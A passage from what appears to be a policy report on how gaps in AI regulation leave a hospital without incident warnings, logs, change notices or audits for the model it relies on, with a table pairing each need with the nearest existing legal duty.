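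Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that money is the main obstacle, and that development banks and charities should make independent audits a condition of their funding. Eticas sells such audits and would gain from the rule, but the Brazilian case supports the argument. A funder's condition would bind the hospital and its software firm, but would be much less likely to bind a foreign developer that takes none of the funder's money. Auditors might therefore be able to test the finished system but not see how the developer trained or monitored the model.

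Governments could negotiate better terms by buying AI services jointly. They could demand incident notices and longer retirement periods, because a developer that refused would lose all their business at once. They would first have to agree on their demands, and any government that already depended heavily on the developer would be tempted to settle early.

### Duties that nobody bears

The table sets out what the hospital would need and the nearest duty in the laws above.

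| What the hospital needs | Nearest existing duty | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that its model failed at another hospital | Developers of the most capable models report serious incidents to the AI Office | Neither the developer nor the AI Office has to tell other hospitals |
| Logs from every company that handled a request | Makers and deployers of high-risk products will keep theirs for six months | Developers and platforms may delete theirs sooner or store nothing |
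| Notice before a model or its safety filters change | Developers keep their documentation up to date | No fixed notice period, and no duty to inform the hospital |
| Continued access to a model it relies on | Cloud companies must keep their services to finance resilient | A developer may stop selling the model |
| A replacement that works | Cloud companies help customers move their data | Nobody has to reserve capacity or offer an equivalent model |
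| A test of the whole chain, from patient record to signed letter | Makers of high-risk products will have to test them | Discharge letters are probably not high-risk |
| An independent check in a country with little leverage | Some funders pay for audits | Nobody has to commission one, publish it or give the auditor access to the model |
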